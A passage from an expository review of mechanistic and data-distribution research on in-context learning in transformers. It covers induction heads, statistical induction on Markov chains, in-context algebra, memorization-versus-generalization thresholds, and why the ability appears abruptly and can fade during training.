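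Other networks get the same behaviour from a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and reads the token there. In "A B C A", the earlier head passes on position 1, and the induction head shifts it to position 2, where B is. Because the circuit varies, they defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated random tokens, the head must read the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability.

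### Evidence that the circuit drives in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues asked whether the narrow skill of copying a repeated phrase accounts for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had MLPs and others had only attention. Six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters.

They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This measure includes every way a longer context helps prediction, not only learning a task from examples, so a model could do well on it without being able to solve GPT-3's word puzzles.

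In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. In the same period, induction heads formed and the average loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this abrupt shift in a model's behaviour a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

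The predictions changed as one would expect from the circuit. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

This evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues ruled out some other causes, since no scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing and small models trained only on books went through the same change. But they could not exclude a common cause. Perhaps this is when a network first learns to make its layers work together, which would allow induction heads and many other circuits to form at once. For the larger models they also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from the whole of training, so a coincidence in time is less surprising there. (Why the change is so abrupt is a separate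 question.)

The score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only compares predictions at token 50 with those at token 500.

To get closer to a cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" networks, each head mixes the key at position j with the key from the position before:

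kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. If s is 0, the key at B in "A B C A" is simply the key of A, and a single head can find B without help from an earlier layer. One-layer networks with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer networks developed it sooner than before. This is better evidence than the coincidence in time, because the experimenters moved the phase change themselves. It also shows that one layer fails for lack of a particular piece of information in the key, and not because depth matters in some general way.

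The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling a component to see what depends on it. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time setting the output of one head to zero. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from the induction heads. Most of the other heads raised the score when removed, apparently because their removal damaged ordinary prediction and left more for the context to contribute. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, since some in-context learning could come from attention and MLPs acting together. The team did not ablate the larger models, because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model.

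Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" rating in the bottom right-hand cell seems generous. It rests on similar curves in small and large models, plus a few striking examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. In one, each line of the prompt paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number unique to that combination of categories, as in "July bird: 0" and "June grape: 1". One head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination of categories, even though the words differed. Another head linked words in an English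 sentence to their French and German translations. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens, so a head that copies exact repetitions can also match by meaning. But a few examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way, and only later tests compared induction heads with other candidates, such as function-vector heads.

### From copying to counting

In real text, the same token can be followed by several others, so counting how often each has followed it is usually a better way to predict the next token than copying the most recent one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens and random transition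 probabilities, so the network had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

Suppose the tokens are A and B, and the sequence so far is

A B A B A A B A.

The current token is A. Of the four earlier A's, three came before a B and one before another A. If all transition probabilities were equally likely in advance, the best estimate of the probability that token j follows token i is

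(cᵢⱼ + 1)/(Nᵢ + k),

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i, Nᵢ is the number of transitions from i, and k is the number of possible tokens. This gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, for B and 33% for A. The added terms keep the estimate cautious when there is little data. With 300 B's after 400 A's, the estimate would be 74.9%, almost the same as the raw frequency of 75%.

The induction circuit needs little change to do this. The first layer again marks each position with the token before it. The second layer gives equal weight to every position marked "preceded by A". The four such positions contain B, B, A and B. Since attention averages the values it reads, the result is three quarters B and one quarter A, which is the raw frequency. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, and by the end of training its attention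 matched this construction and its loss was close to that of the Bayes predictor. A one-layer transformer never reached a similarly low loss.

The two-layer network went through three stages during training. At first it gave every token the same probability. Then it based each token's probability on how often that token appeared in the sequence, ignoring the order. In the example, this gives A the highest probability because it makes up five of the eight tokens, although B is the better prediction. After a long period with little progress, the network quickly switched to counting transitions.

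Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the middle stage delays learning to count transitions. They trained other networks on chains in which the overall frequency of tokens gave no useful information. These networks learned to count transitions much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Mathematical analysis of a simplified network suggested that the delay occurs because the first layer receives a clear signal about what to learn only after the second has begun to match tokens correctly. The evidence that the layers learn in this order was less clear in the full transformer.

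Edelman and colleagues also tried sequences where the next token depends on the last two. A transformer with three heads per layer learned in four stages, considering zero, one, two and finally three tokens at a time, and approached the best possible loss. A transformer with one head per layer did no better than counting pairs of tokens.

One limit of this work, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, is that the training data were unlimited, so the network never had a fixed set of chains it could have memorized instead. Another is that the "+ 1" in the formula is right only if all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance. A network that has learned this assumption could do worse where it is false, particularly in short sequences.

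### Tokens with no fixed meaning

An induction head can only reuse what the context already contains. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small transformer can also work out an answer it has not seen, using symbols whose meanings change between sequences.

Their data came from groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to certain laws. The hours on a clock are an example, with addition as the rule. Each sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "mk = r", and the network had to complete the last one. The researchers reassigned the 16 available letters to group elements for every sequence, so the network could not store anything useful about "m". The network had four layers with eight heads each, and its training data covered 11 groups with up to 10 elements each.

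In sequences of 200 facts, about 90% of the questions have already appeared with their answers, so the network can answer them by copying. The informative test leaves out both the fact in question and its mirror image ("km" for "mk"). Given enough facts, the network was still almost always right, including on eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

To find out how it did this, Todd and colleagues wrote sequences that each allowed one particular method, and then swapped the activity of individual heads between sequences. They identified several methods:

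- **Copying.** One head in the last layer reads the answer to an earlier copy of the question. Transplanting its activity into a sequence without such a copy raised the probability of the target answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. If only the mirror image is available, the same head copies from that. This is a mistake in groups where order matters, but the head usually promotes whatever it reads, right or wrong.
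- **Recognizing the identity.** Every group has one element that leaves the others unchanged, like 0 in addition. If the context shows that r is this element, then "mr" must equal m. One head raises the probability of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers that of the identity, which leaves the right answer.
- **Elimination.** In a group, combining m with different elements always gives different results. If a group consists of k, m and r, and the context contains "mk = r" and "mr = m", then "mm" can only be k. The network keeps track of which letters belong to the same group and separately rules out the answers already taken.

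Accuracy was at least 92% on sequences designed for each of these methods, but only about 60% on sequences that required associativity, where the network must combine several facts to derive a new one. Todd and colleagues also wrote ordinary programs for all the methods, including associativity. On questions that copying could not answer, the programs together solved 84.7% on average across sequence lengths, compared with the network's 87.3%. Some of the network's ability therefore remains unexplained, particularly since the network had only partly learned associativity.

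These results complicate the division between in-context and in-weights learning. The meaning of each letter comes entirely from the context, but the laws of groups must come from training, since no sequence states them. When Todd and colleagues tested the network on magmas, which have a rule for combining elements but need not obey any other laws, its accuracy collapsed. This would be expected if the network relied on the group laws, but without them even a perfect reasoner often could not derive a missing answer.

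The skills appeared in much the same order in every training run. The network first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong to the same group. Copying came next, with a sharp drop in the loss. Identity recognition and elimination improved together and more gradually, perhaps because both involve suppressing wrong answers. Associativity came last.

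## Which training data favour learning from context over memorizing?

The networks trained on Markov chains and made-up algebra problems had little to gain from memorizing, because every training sequence used a new chain or gave the letters new meanings. In ordinary text, some words and facts recur constantly and others rarely, so a model can often predict the next token either from its weights or from the context. Researchers study when a network relies on each by building toy datasets in which they control how many distinct items the data contain and how often each one recurs.

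### Recognizing a familiar source

Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as a kind of recognition. Training documents tend to stick to a pattern. A short biography, for example, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that works out what kind of document it is reading can predict the rest better. The same habit helps with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". If the model infers that the examples come from biographies, it will predict "Polish". In symbols,

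p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt),

where c runs over the possible sources, which Xie and colleagues call concepts. If each example is three times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, five examples make the right one 3⁵ = 243 times as probable, and the rival hardly affects the prediction.

However, prompts differ from the documents in the training data. Biographies rarely go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal with enough examples, provided the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

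GINC is a dataset for testing in-context learning, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five hidden Markov models (HMMs), in which an unobserved state changes at random and each state produces tokens with its own probabilities. The accuracy of networks trained on GINC rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The examples stopped helping if the training data came from only one HMM or consisted of random transitions. The transformer could use the examples to recognize an HMM from its training data, but it could not learn from them when the prompts came from five new HMMs.

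### Bursts, rare items and skewed frequencies

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for data that would teach a network to handle things it had never seen. They used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and a ninth image for a 12-layer transformer to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. But in some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label from there. Text is bursty too, since a rare name that appears once in an article often appears again.

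One test measured learning from context, using two unseen characters labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each in the context. The other measured memorizing by asking for the label of a familiar character that did not appear in the context. Training on a higher share of bursty sequences improved performance on the first test and reduced it on the second. With 90% bursty sequences, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many characters. It also became stronger when each character had several possible labels, or when the drawings of a character varied. Varied drawings make the task harder, so the researchers had not expected them to help, but they hindered memorizing more than they hindered comparing images within the context.

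In all these experiments the network was good at one test or the other, whereas language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities by making some characters much more common than others. After enlarging the set to 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping the images, they gave the x-th most common class a probability proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1, the ten most common classes make up 29% of the data, and a network trained on this mixture memorized those ten and could still learn unseen characters from context. With α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a much larger α, it mostly memorized. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

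A later experiment supports that warning. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave a similar task to two-layer transformers and to people. The answer was always three steps clockwise from a copy of the query image, so learners could discover this rule or memorize each image's label. Transformers again learned from context when all images were equally common and memorized when a few dominated. But at α = 1, only about half of them learned the task at all, and the researchers needed a different mixture of repeated and varied examples to get both abilities. The human participants showed the same trade-off:

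| Training data | New images, answer from context | Familiar images, answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All images equally common (α = 0) | 85.7% correct | 7.3% correct |
| A few images dominate (α = 4) | 17.0% correct | 97.4% correct |

People also benefited from seeing varied examples early in training, and transformers did not.

The network's design also matters. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, including LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. They matched the transformer's size and depth and tried many training settings, but the recurrent networks never did better than chance on unseen characters. On GINC, however, LSTMs beat transformers (with the smallest vocabulary, 95.8% against 84.7% for the best transformer). The difference between the tasks can explain this, because a summary is enough to identify one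 of five sources, while labelling a new character requires comparing it with particular earlier images, which attention does directly. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's LSTMs also failed to learn from context, though they note that recurrent networks can do so under some conditions.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why rarity matters in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. They analysed a model that chooses, for each input, between a memorizing predictor and one that copies labels from the context. The memorizing predictor's excess error shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of times the input has appeared in training. The copying predictor's error depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains, and more training cannot remove that error. The copying predictor is therefore better for rare inputs, but the memorizing predictor eventually overtakes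 it as an input becomes common. They also point out that a rare class becomes familiar if training lasts long enough.

### Going beyond the pool of training tasks

A transformer trained on GINC could not handle a new source, but Garg and colleagues' transformer could fit new linear functions. One difference is that GINC had five sources, while Garg and colleagues used millions of functions. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied numbers of training tasks between these two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

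They drew a pool of M coefficient vectors before training, and each regression problem used a vector from that pool with new inputs and new noise. The inputs had 8 dimensions, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance σ² was 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers. They compared it with two Bayes predictors that assume different task distributions.

The first knows the pool and assumes that the answer is in it. It predicts with a weighted average of the M vectors, where the weight of vector wᵢ is proportional to

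exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

and Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far. With σ² = 0.25, a vector whose Eᵢ is larger by 1 gets about a seventh of the weight. This pool predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which assumes that the coefficients could be anything, with a normal distribution. It is the best predictor for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the pool predictor, so it did very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the pool predictor's did. To test whether this was only because the network had trained too little on each task, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression with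 up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but closer to it from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, even though the pool was still finite and the network trained on thousands of sequences from each task. With that many training tasks, it solved new tasks as well as ridge regression.

The researchers call this result non-Bayesian. Training minimizes only the loss on the pool, and the pool predictor is the Bayes predictor for those data, so a transformer that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than the lowest possible. To test whether the transformer simply remembered the tasks imprecisely, the researchers also blurred the pool by replacing each vector with a small cloud of similar ones. Even with the best amount of blur, the resulting predictor did worse than the transformer on new tasks.

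The name is a little misleading, because ridge regression is also a Bayes predictor, only with a different prior (the assumption about which tasks are likely before seeing any examples). Much of Xie and colleagues' account therefore still holds. It describes the network well when there are few training tasks, and when there are many, the network still combines evidence from the prompt as Bayesian inference would. But the prior is then broader than the list of training tasks, so it must come partly from something else about the network or its training.

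### Four ways to continue a Markov chain

Regression tasks show which predictor a network resembles, but Markov chains make it easier to see how the network computes its predictions. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 random chains, each with ten states. Unlike Edelman and colleagues' networks, these transformers could memorize the chains.

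Park and colleagues found that four methods account for the networks' predictions. The methods differ in whether the network counts single states or transitions between them, and in whether it uses the counts to identify a training chain or predicts from them directly. To test which counts a network used, they shuffled the context, which preserves the single-state counts but disrupts the transitions. To test how it used the counts, they gave it sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions leaned towards the training chains.

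A trained network can also mix methods. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four methods to the network's predictions on training chains, and the fit was almost perfect. The same weights then predicted how the network's performance on new chains would change during training.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) extended this setting in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and looked for the circuit behind each method. They describe the methods as four Bayes predictors. Each predictor averages transition probabilities over a set of chains, weighting each chain by how well it explains the context. The set contains only the K training chains for the memorizing predictors and every possible chain for the generalizing ones.

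A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and two training chains. The forward chain moves from A to B, B to C or C to A with probability 0.8, and makes each other move (including staying put) with probability 0.1. The backward chain has the same probabilities with the direction reversed. The context is

A B C A B.

2-Mem, the memorizing predictor that uses transitions, compares the two chains. All four transitions go forward, so their probability is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 under the forward chain and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 under the backward one. The forward chain is 4,096 times as likely, so 2-Mem gives C its forward-chain probability of 80%.

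The generalizing predictor that uses transitions, 2-Gen, does not use the training chains. It adds one to the count of every possible transition, as the Bayes predictor for Edelman and colleagues' chains does. The only transition from B so far was to C, so C gets (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 50%.

The other two predictors ignore the order of the context. 1-Gen uses only the frequency of each state. 1-Mem tries to identify the chain from these frequencies, but here both chains visit all three states equally often in the long run, so it gives them equal weight. The predictions for the next state are:

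| Predictor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen: state frequencies, any chain | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2-Gen: transitions, any chain | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1-Mem: state frequencies, training chains | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2-Mem: transitions, training chains | 10% | 10% | 80% |

2-Mem needs little context when it was trained on the chain, but its predictions can be badly wrong on a new one. If 80 of the 100 Bs so far were followed by another B, 2-Gen gives a 81/103 (79%) probability that B will follow the next B. 2-Mem gives 10%, because the probability is no higher than that in either training chain.

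### Four phases and their circuits

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head and an MLP per layer, on different numbers of ten-state chains. Every network first learned 1-Gen. With few chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many, it switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it moved to 2-Gen and later drifted into 2-Mem. In each of these four phases, the network's predictions stayed close to those of one Bayes predictor.

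To find the circuits, the researchers treated the network as a graph, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. They ablated one edge at a time by replacing the vector it carried with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges whose ablation changed the predictions most, removed all the others at once, and checked whether the remaining circuit gave similar predictions.

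In both circuits for state frequencies, 1-Gen and 1-Mem, the first attention head averages the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each state. In 1-Gen, the first MLP turns this average into a prediction, and the current state has almost no effect. In 1-Mem, both MLPs combine the average with the current state to retrieve memorized transition probabilities.

2-Gen uses an induction head of the statistical kind that Edelman and colleagues described. 2-Mem starts the same way, with the first head reading the previous state, but from there the circuit is different:

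1. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. The second attention head averages these vectors over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the result a task vector, because it identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces the probabilities stored for that chain.

The first MLP is essential because it is nonlinear. If each pair's vector were the sum of one part for each state, the average would contain only state frequencies, and the forward and backward chains in the example would have the same average.

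The best evidence for this circuit is that when the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and put it into a sequence from another, the network predicted with the first chain's probabilities. They traced the circuit in a network trained on 32 chains, and it is less complete for networks that memorize more. With 64 or 128 chains, transplanting the task vector still worked, but the researchers had to keep many more edges to preserve performance.

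### How the induction head forms

Each layer of an induction head is of little use without the other, so it is not obvious how a network learns both. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified attention-only network. Two numbers describe most of the network's progress during training: the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state (δ) and the strength of the second layer's matching (β).

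β and δ both start at zero, where the network does no better than 1-Gen. A rough calculation suggests that the loss there depends only on the product βδ, so changing only one of them from zero does not affect the loss. It also does not explain why both would become positive rather than negative. A more careful calculation found two small effects that push both towards positive values.

- **Returning states.** In random ten-state chains, the probability of being back in the same state after two steps averages 10.8%, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. The previous state is therefore a weak clue to the next one, and δ grows.
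- **Uneven averages.** Before the first layer becomes selective, it averages everything up to each position. If B has just followed A, the average at B's position contains slightly more A than it otherwise would. Matching the current state against these averages therefore slightly favours positions that came after the same state, and β grows.

Once both numbers are large enough, softmax concentrates the attention on the right positions and the loss drops sharply. Gibson and colleagues tested the first effect by randomly replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the clue. As the theory predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly. The theory's prediction of how the delay depends on sequence length also held in the simplified network and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. The theory does not fully cover the optimizers and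 position encodings that researchers normally use.

### A race and a storage limit

One explanation for why more varied data lead to generalization is that the network runs out of room to memorize. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2025) offers another, which treats the memorizing and generalizing circuits as largely independent, so that whether the network generalizes depends on how fast each one develops. Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations, at two different thresholds.

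The lower threshold, K₁*, is about 94 chains. With fewer chains, the network goes straight from 1-Gen to memorizing, and with more, the induction head forms first. The induction head takes the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing slows down as chains are added. Once one circuit gets ahead, the network relies on it more, which weakens the training signal to the other. In 64 runs with 94 chains that differed only in their random seed, the induction head either formed early or did not form at all.

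Two interventions support this account. Making the first layer learn more slowly to read the previous state, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled K₁*. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, which makes memorizing easier, raised K₁* about tenfold.

The upper threshold, K₂*, is about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, a network that has learned to generalize eventually memorizes if training continues; above K₂*, it should never do so. No finite training run can confirm this, so the researchers measured how long networks kept generalizing before they began to memorize. This time grew roughly as 1/(K₂* − K)², so going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains would quadruple it. Extrapolating this curve gave the estimate of 7,000, but a second extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks had memorized, gave about 5,000. K₂* is therefore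 much less certain than K₁*.

Limited storage is a plausible reason for the upper limit. A ten-state chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the network has only about 90,000 weights. In a simplified model of the 2-Mem circuit, the limit rose steeply with the size of the task vector. It fell to a tenth of its value when the researchers removed a hidden layer from the second MLP, but hardly changed when they made the first MLP deeper. The network seems to have more difficulty retrieving the right probabilities than identifying the chain.

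Raventós and colleagues' threshold looks more like K₂* than K₁*, because it separates pools that the network moves towards memorizing from pools where more training improves it on new tasks. The threshold was also lower for a smaller transformer, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and did not change when that network was trained four times as long. If the same mechanism is at work, a storage limit would explain why the transformer did not reach the lowest training loss. A storage limit would also fit the failure of the blurred pool, since a network can switch to a separate generalizing circuit instead of remembering every task imprecisely. But Gibson and colleagues did not study regression, so the connection is only likely.

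### What counts as diversity

The studies agree that a few sources repeated often favour memorizing, and that many sources, each seen rarely, favour working from the context. But they count different things, so the numbers are not comparable:

| Study | What the researchers counted | What the network must store for each | Where behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Characters | One label | Gradually, from 100 to 12,800 |
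| Raventós and colleagues | Regression tasks | 8 coefficients | Between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| Park and colleagues | Markov chains | 90 probabilities | About 64, early in training |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | 90 probabilities | About 94 and about 7,000 |

The amount a network must store for each task matters. When Park and colleagues reduced the number of states from ten to two, each chain had only two independent probabilities, and networks memorized even 2,048 chains. Making the network's internal vectors four times as wide had a similar effect, raising the number of chains needed for generalization 16-fold. Factors other than the number of sources also helped in the image experiments, including burstiness, which concerns how items are grouped, and varied drawings, which make each item harder to memorize.

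The studies also use "in-context learning" in two senses. Xie and colleagues use it to mean recognizing one of five known sources, which Gibson and colleagues would call memorizing. This may be why larger transformers generally did better on GINC, while in the Markov-chain experiments a wider network needed more varied data before it generalized. Extra capacity helps a network store sources and recognize them later, but it can make the network less likely to learn a method that works on new ones.

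Applying any of these thresholds to a language model would require counting the tasks in its training text, and as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide text into tasks. Some tasks would also be much more common than others, whereas each regression task and each chain had an equal share of the training data. A language model could therefore memorize the common tasks and rely on context for the rare ones, as the image network did with α = 1.

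## Why does in-context learning appear suddenly and sometimes fade?

In Olsson and colleagues' networks, most of the in-context learning appeared within one short stretch of training, even though gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. Such gradual changes can produce a sudden improvement when several parts have to work together, as the two layers of an induction head do.

A minimal example has three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc), with matching rules for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, then bc is only 0.01 and a hardly moves. Training then goes as follows:

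| Time | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

The loss falls by less than a quarter in the first 8.1 units of time and by 90% in the next 1.4. If b and c were already 1, the loss would fall smoothly from the start, with no plateau, and reach 0.037 after 1.2 units.

### Which parts have to be learned

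*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) studied the sudden appearance of in-context learning using a small classification task. Each sequence has eight items, each followed by its label, and a ninth item for the network to label. There are 32 possible labels, and at least one of the eight items belongs to the same class as the ninth. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that picks the label.

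Accuracy first rose slowly from about 1/32 to 1/8, as the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the context. It then jumped to nearly 100% when the first head began to attend to the previous token and the second head to the correct label, as in an induction circuit.

Reddy reduced this to a loss that depends on three numbers. The first layer's attention to the previous token has strength p, the second layer's matching has strength m, and r measures how firmly the classifier links each label it receives to the right output. The loss is

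ln(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′)),

where

z = r(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 16), z′ = r·eʸ/(eʸ + 16) and y = m·eᵖ/(eᵖ + 8).

The 7 counts the wrong labels in the context, and the 24 counts the labels that are not in it. p, m and r all start at zero, which gives a loss of ln 32, or 3.47. Changing p or m has no effect at first, because both z and z′ are multiplied by r. Raising r shrinks the last term and lowers the loss towards ln 8, or 2.08, which is the loss from guessing evenly among the eight labels in the context. m makes a difference only once r has grown, and the effect of p in turn depends on m. In Reddy's simulation, r rose slowly, and then m and p rose sharply together.

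This predicts that the network needs the easy early gain from guessing. Reddy removed that gain by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every context. Only two of six runs then learned from context, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. Edelman and colleagues found the opposite with Markov chains, where an easier strategy, counting single tokens, delayed the better one. The results probably differ because guessing a label from the context trains the output stage that the induction head will need, whereas counting single tokens doesn't usefully train the first layer.

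Reddy inferred the parts from a simplified model. Ablation could check whether a finished network uses them, but it can't show that a circuit's formation caused an ability to develop, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They trained a two-layer transformer to label an image after giving it two labelled ones. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them. The loss stayed at the level of guessing between the two labels and then dropped abruptly.

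They repeated the training but supplied some computations in finished form from the start, a method they call clamping. In these runs, they kept only one head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Still to be learned | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
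| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The plateau largely disappears when only one part is left to learn, as in the example with three numbers. One of the three parts turned out to be copying the label to the output, which earlier work had often assumed was easy. More image classes slowed learning of the match, and more labels slowed learning to copy, but neither change slowed the other part. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

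### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues trained their image-labelling networks for 500,000 steps. In a follow-up, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for 50 million steps in most experiments. The standard network learned 1,600 characters, and every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always copy the answer from the context.

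In-context learning still rose, peaked and declined, while the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on questions that the network could only answer from memory slowly increased. Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data, with two runs for each setting:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher peak, faster decline |
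| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Some characters more common (α = 1) | Later peak, slower decline |
| A few characters dominate (α = 2) | Never appears |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline in the time tested |

The weight penalty was the most reliable remedy, but networks trained with it memorized little or nothing. It worked when applied only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder, and failed when applied only to the attention layers. This fits the idea that memorized labels are stored mainly outside attention and that storing them requires larger weights.

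In-context learning also faded when the items were token vectors from LLaMA, an open language model, instead of images. But Reddy did not see fading in the two-layer network, and suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize a finite set of training data.

Singh and colleagues suggested that in-context learning sometimes fades because it works well but never perfectly. Softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong positions, so copying from context leaves a little loss that memorizing could remove.

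### Help and rivalry between two strategies

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network had two attention layers and no MLPs, and each sequence contained two labelled images and a third to label.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning used both memorized labels and the context. Suppose that character X always has label 24 in training and Y always has 25. If a test sequence swaps the two labels, a network that copies from the context answers 25 for X. Late in training, the network answered 24 instead, but it almost never did so when 24 was missing from the context. It was searching the labels in the context for the one it had learned to associate with X, a strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning.

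To locate the change, they combined layers from different stages of training. When they used the second layer from the end of training, the network behaved almost exactly as it originally had at every stage after the initial plateau. When they fixed the first layer at one stage, the behaviour stayed fixed too. So both strategies use the same second layer, and the switch happens in the first, where the heads go from attending to the previous token to attending to the current position.

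Other experiments tested whether this sharing helps in-context learning to develop. When the labels changed at random between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work, the network went a long time without improving. It learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training using the hybrid. That layer might have kept something from an earlier period of in-context learning, so they also tried second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. These helped only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training.

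In-context learning does not seem to help the hybrid in return. When the researchers prevented the first layer from reading the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid still developed much as usual.

To test whether the hybrid competes with in-context learning, they took networks trained only for the hybrid and switched them to the ordinary data. If the switch came early, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. If the hybrid had fully formed before the switch, in-context learning never appeared.

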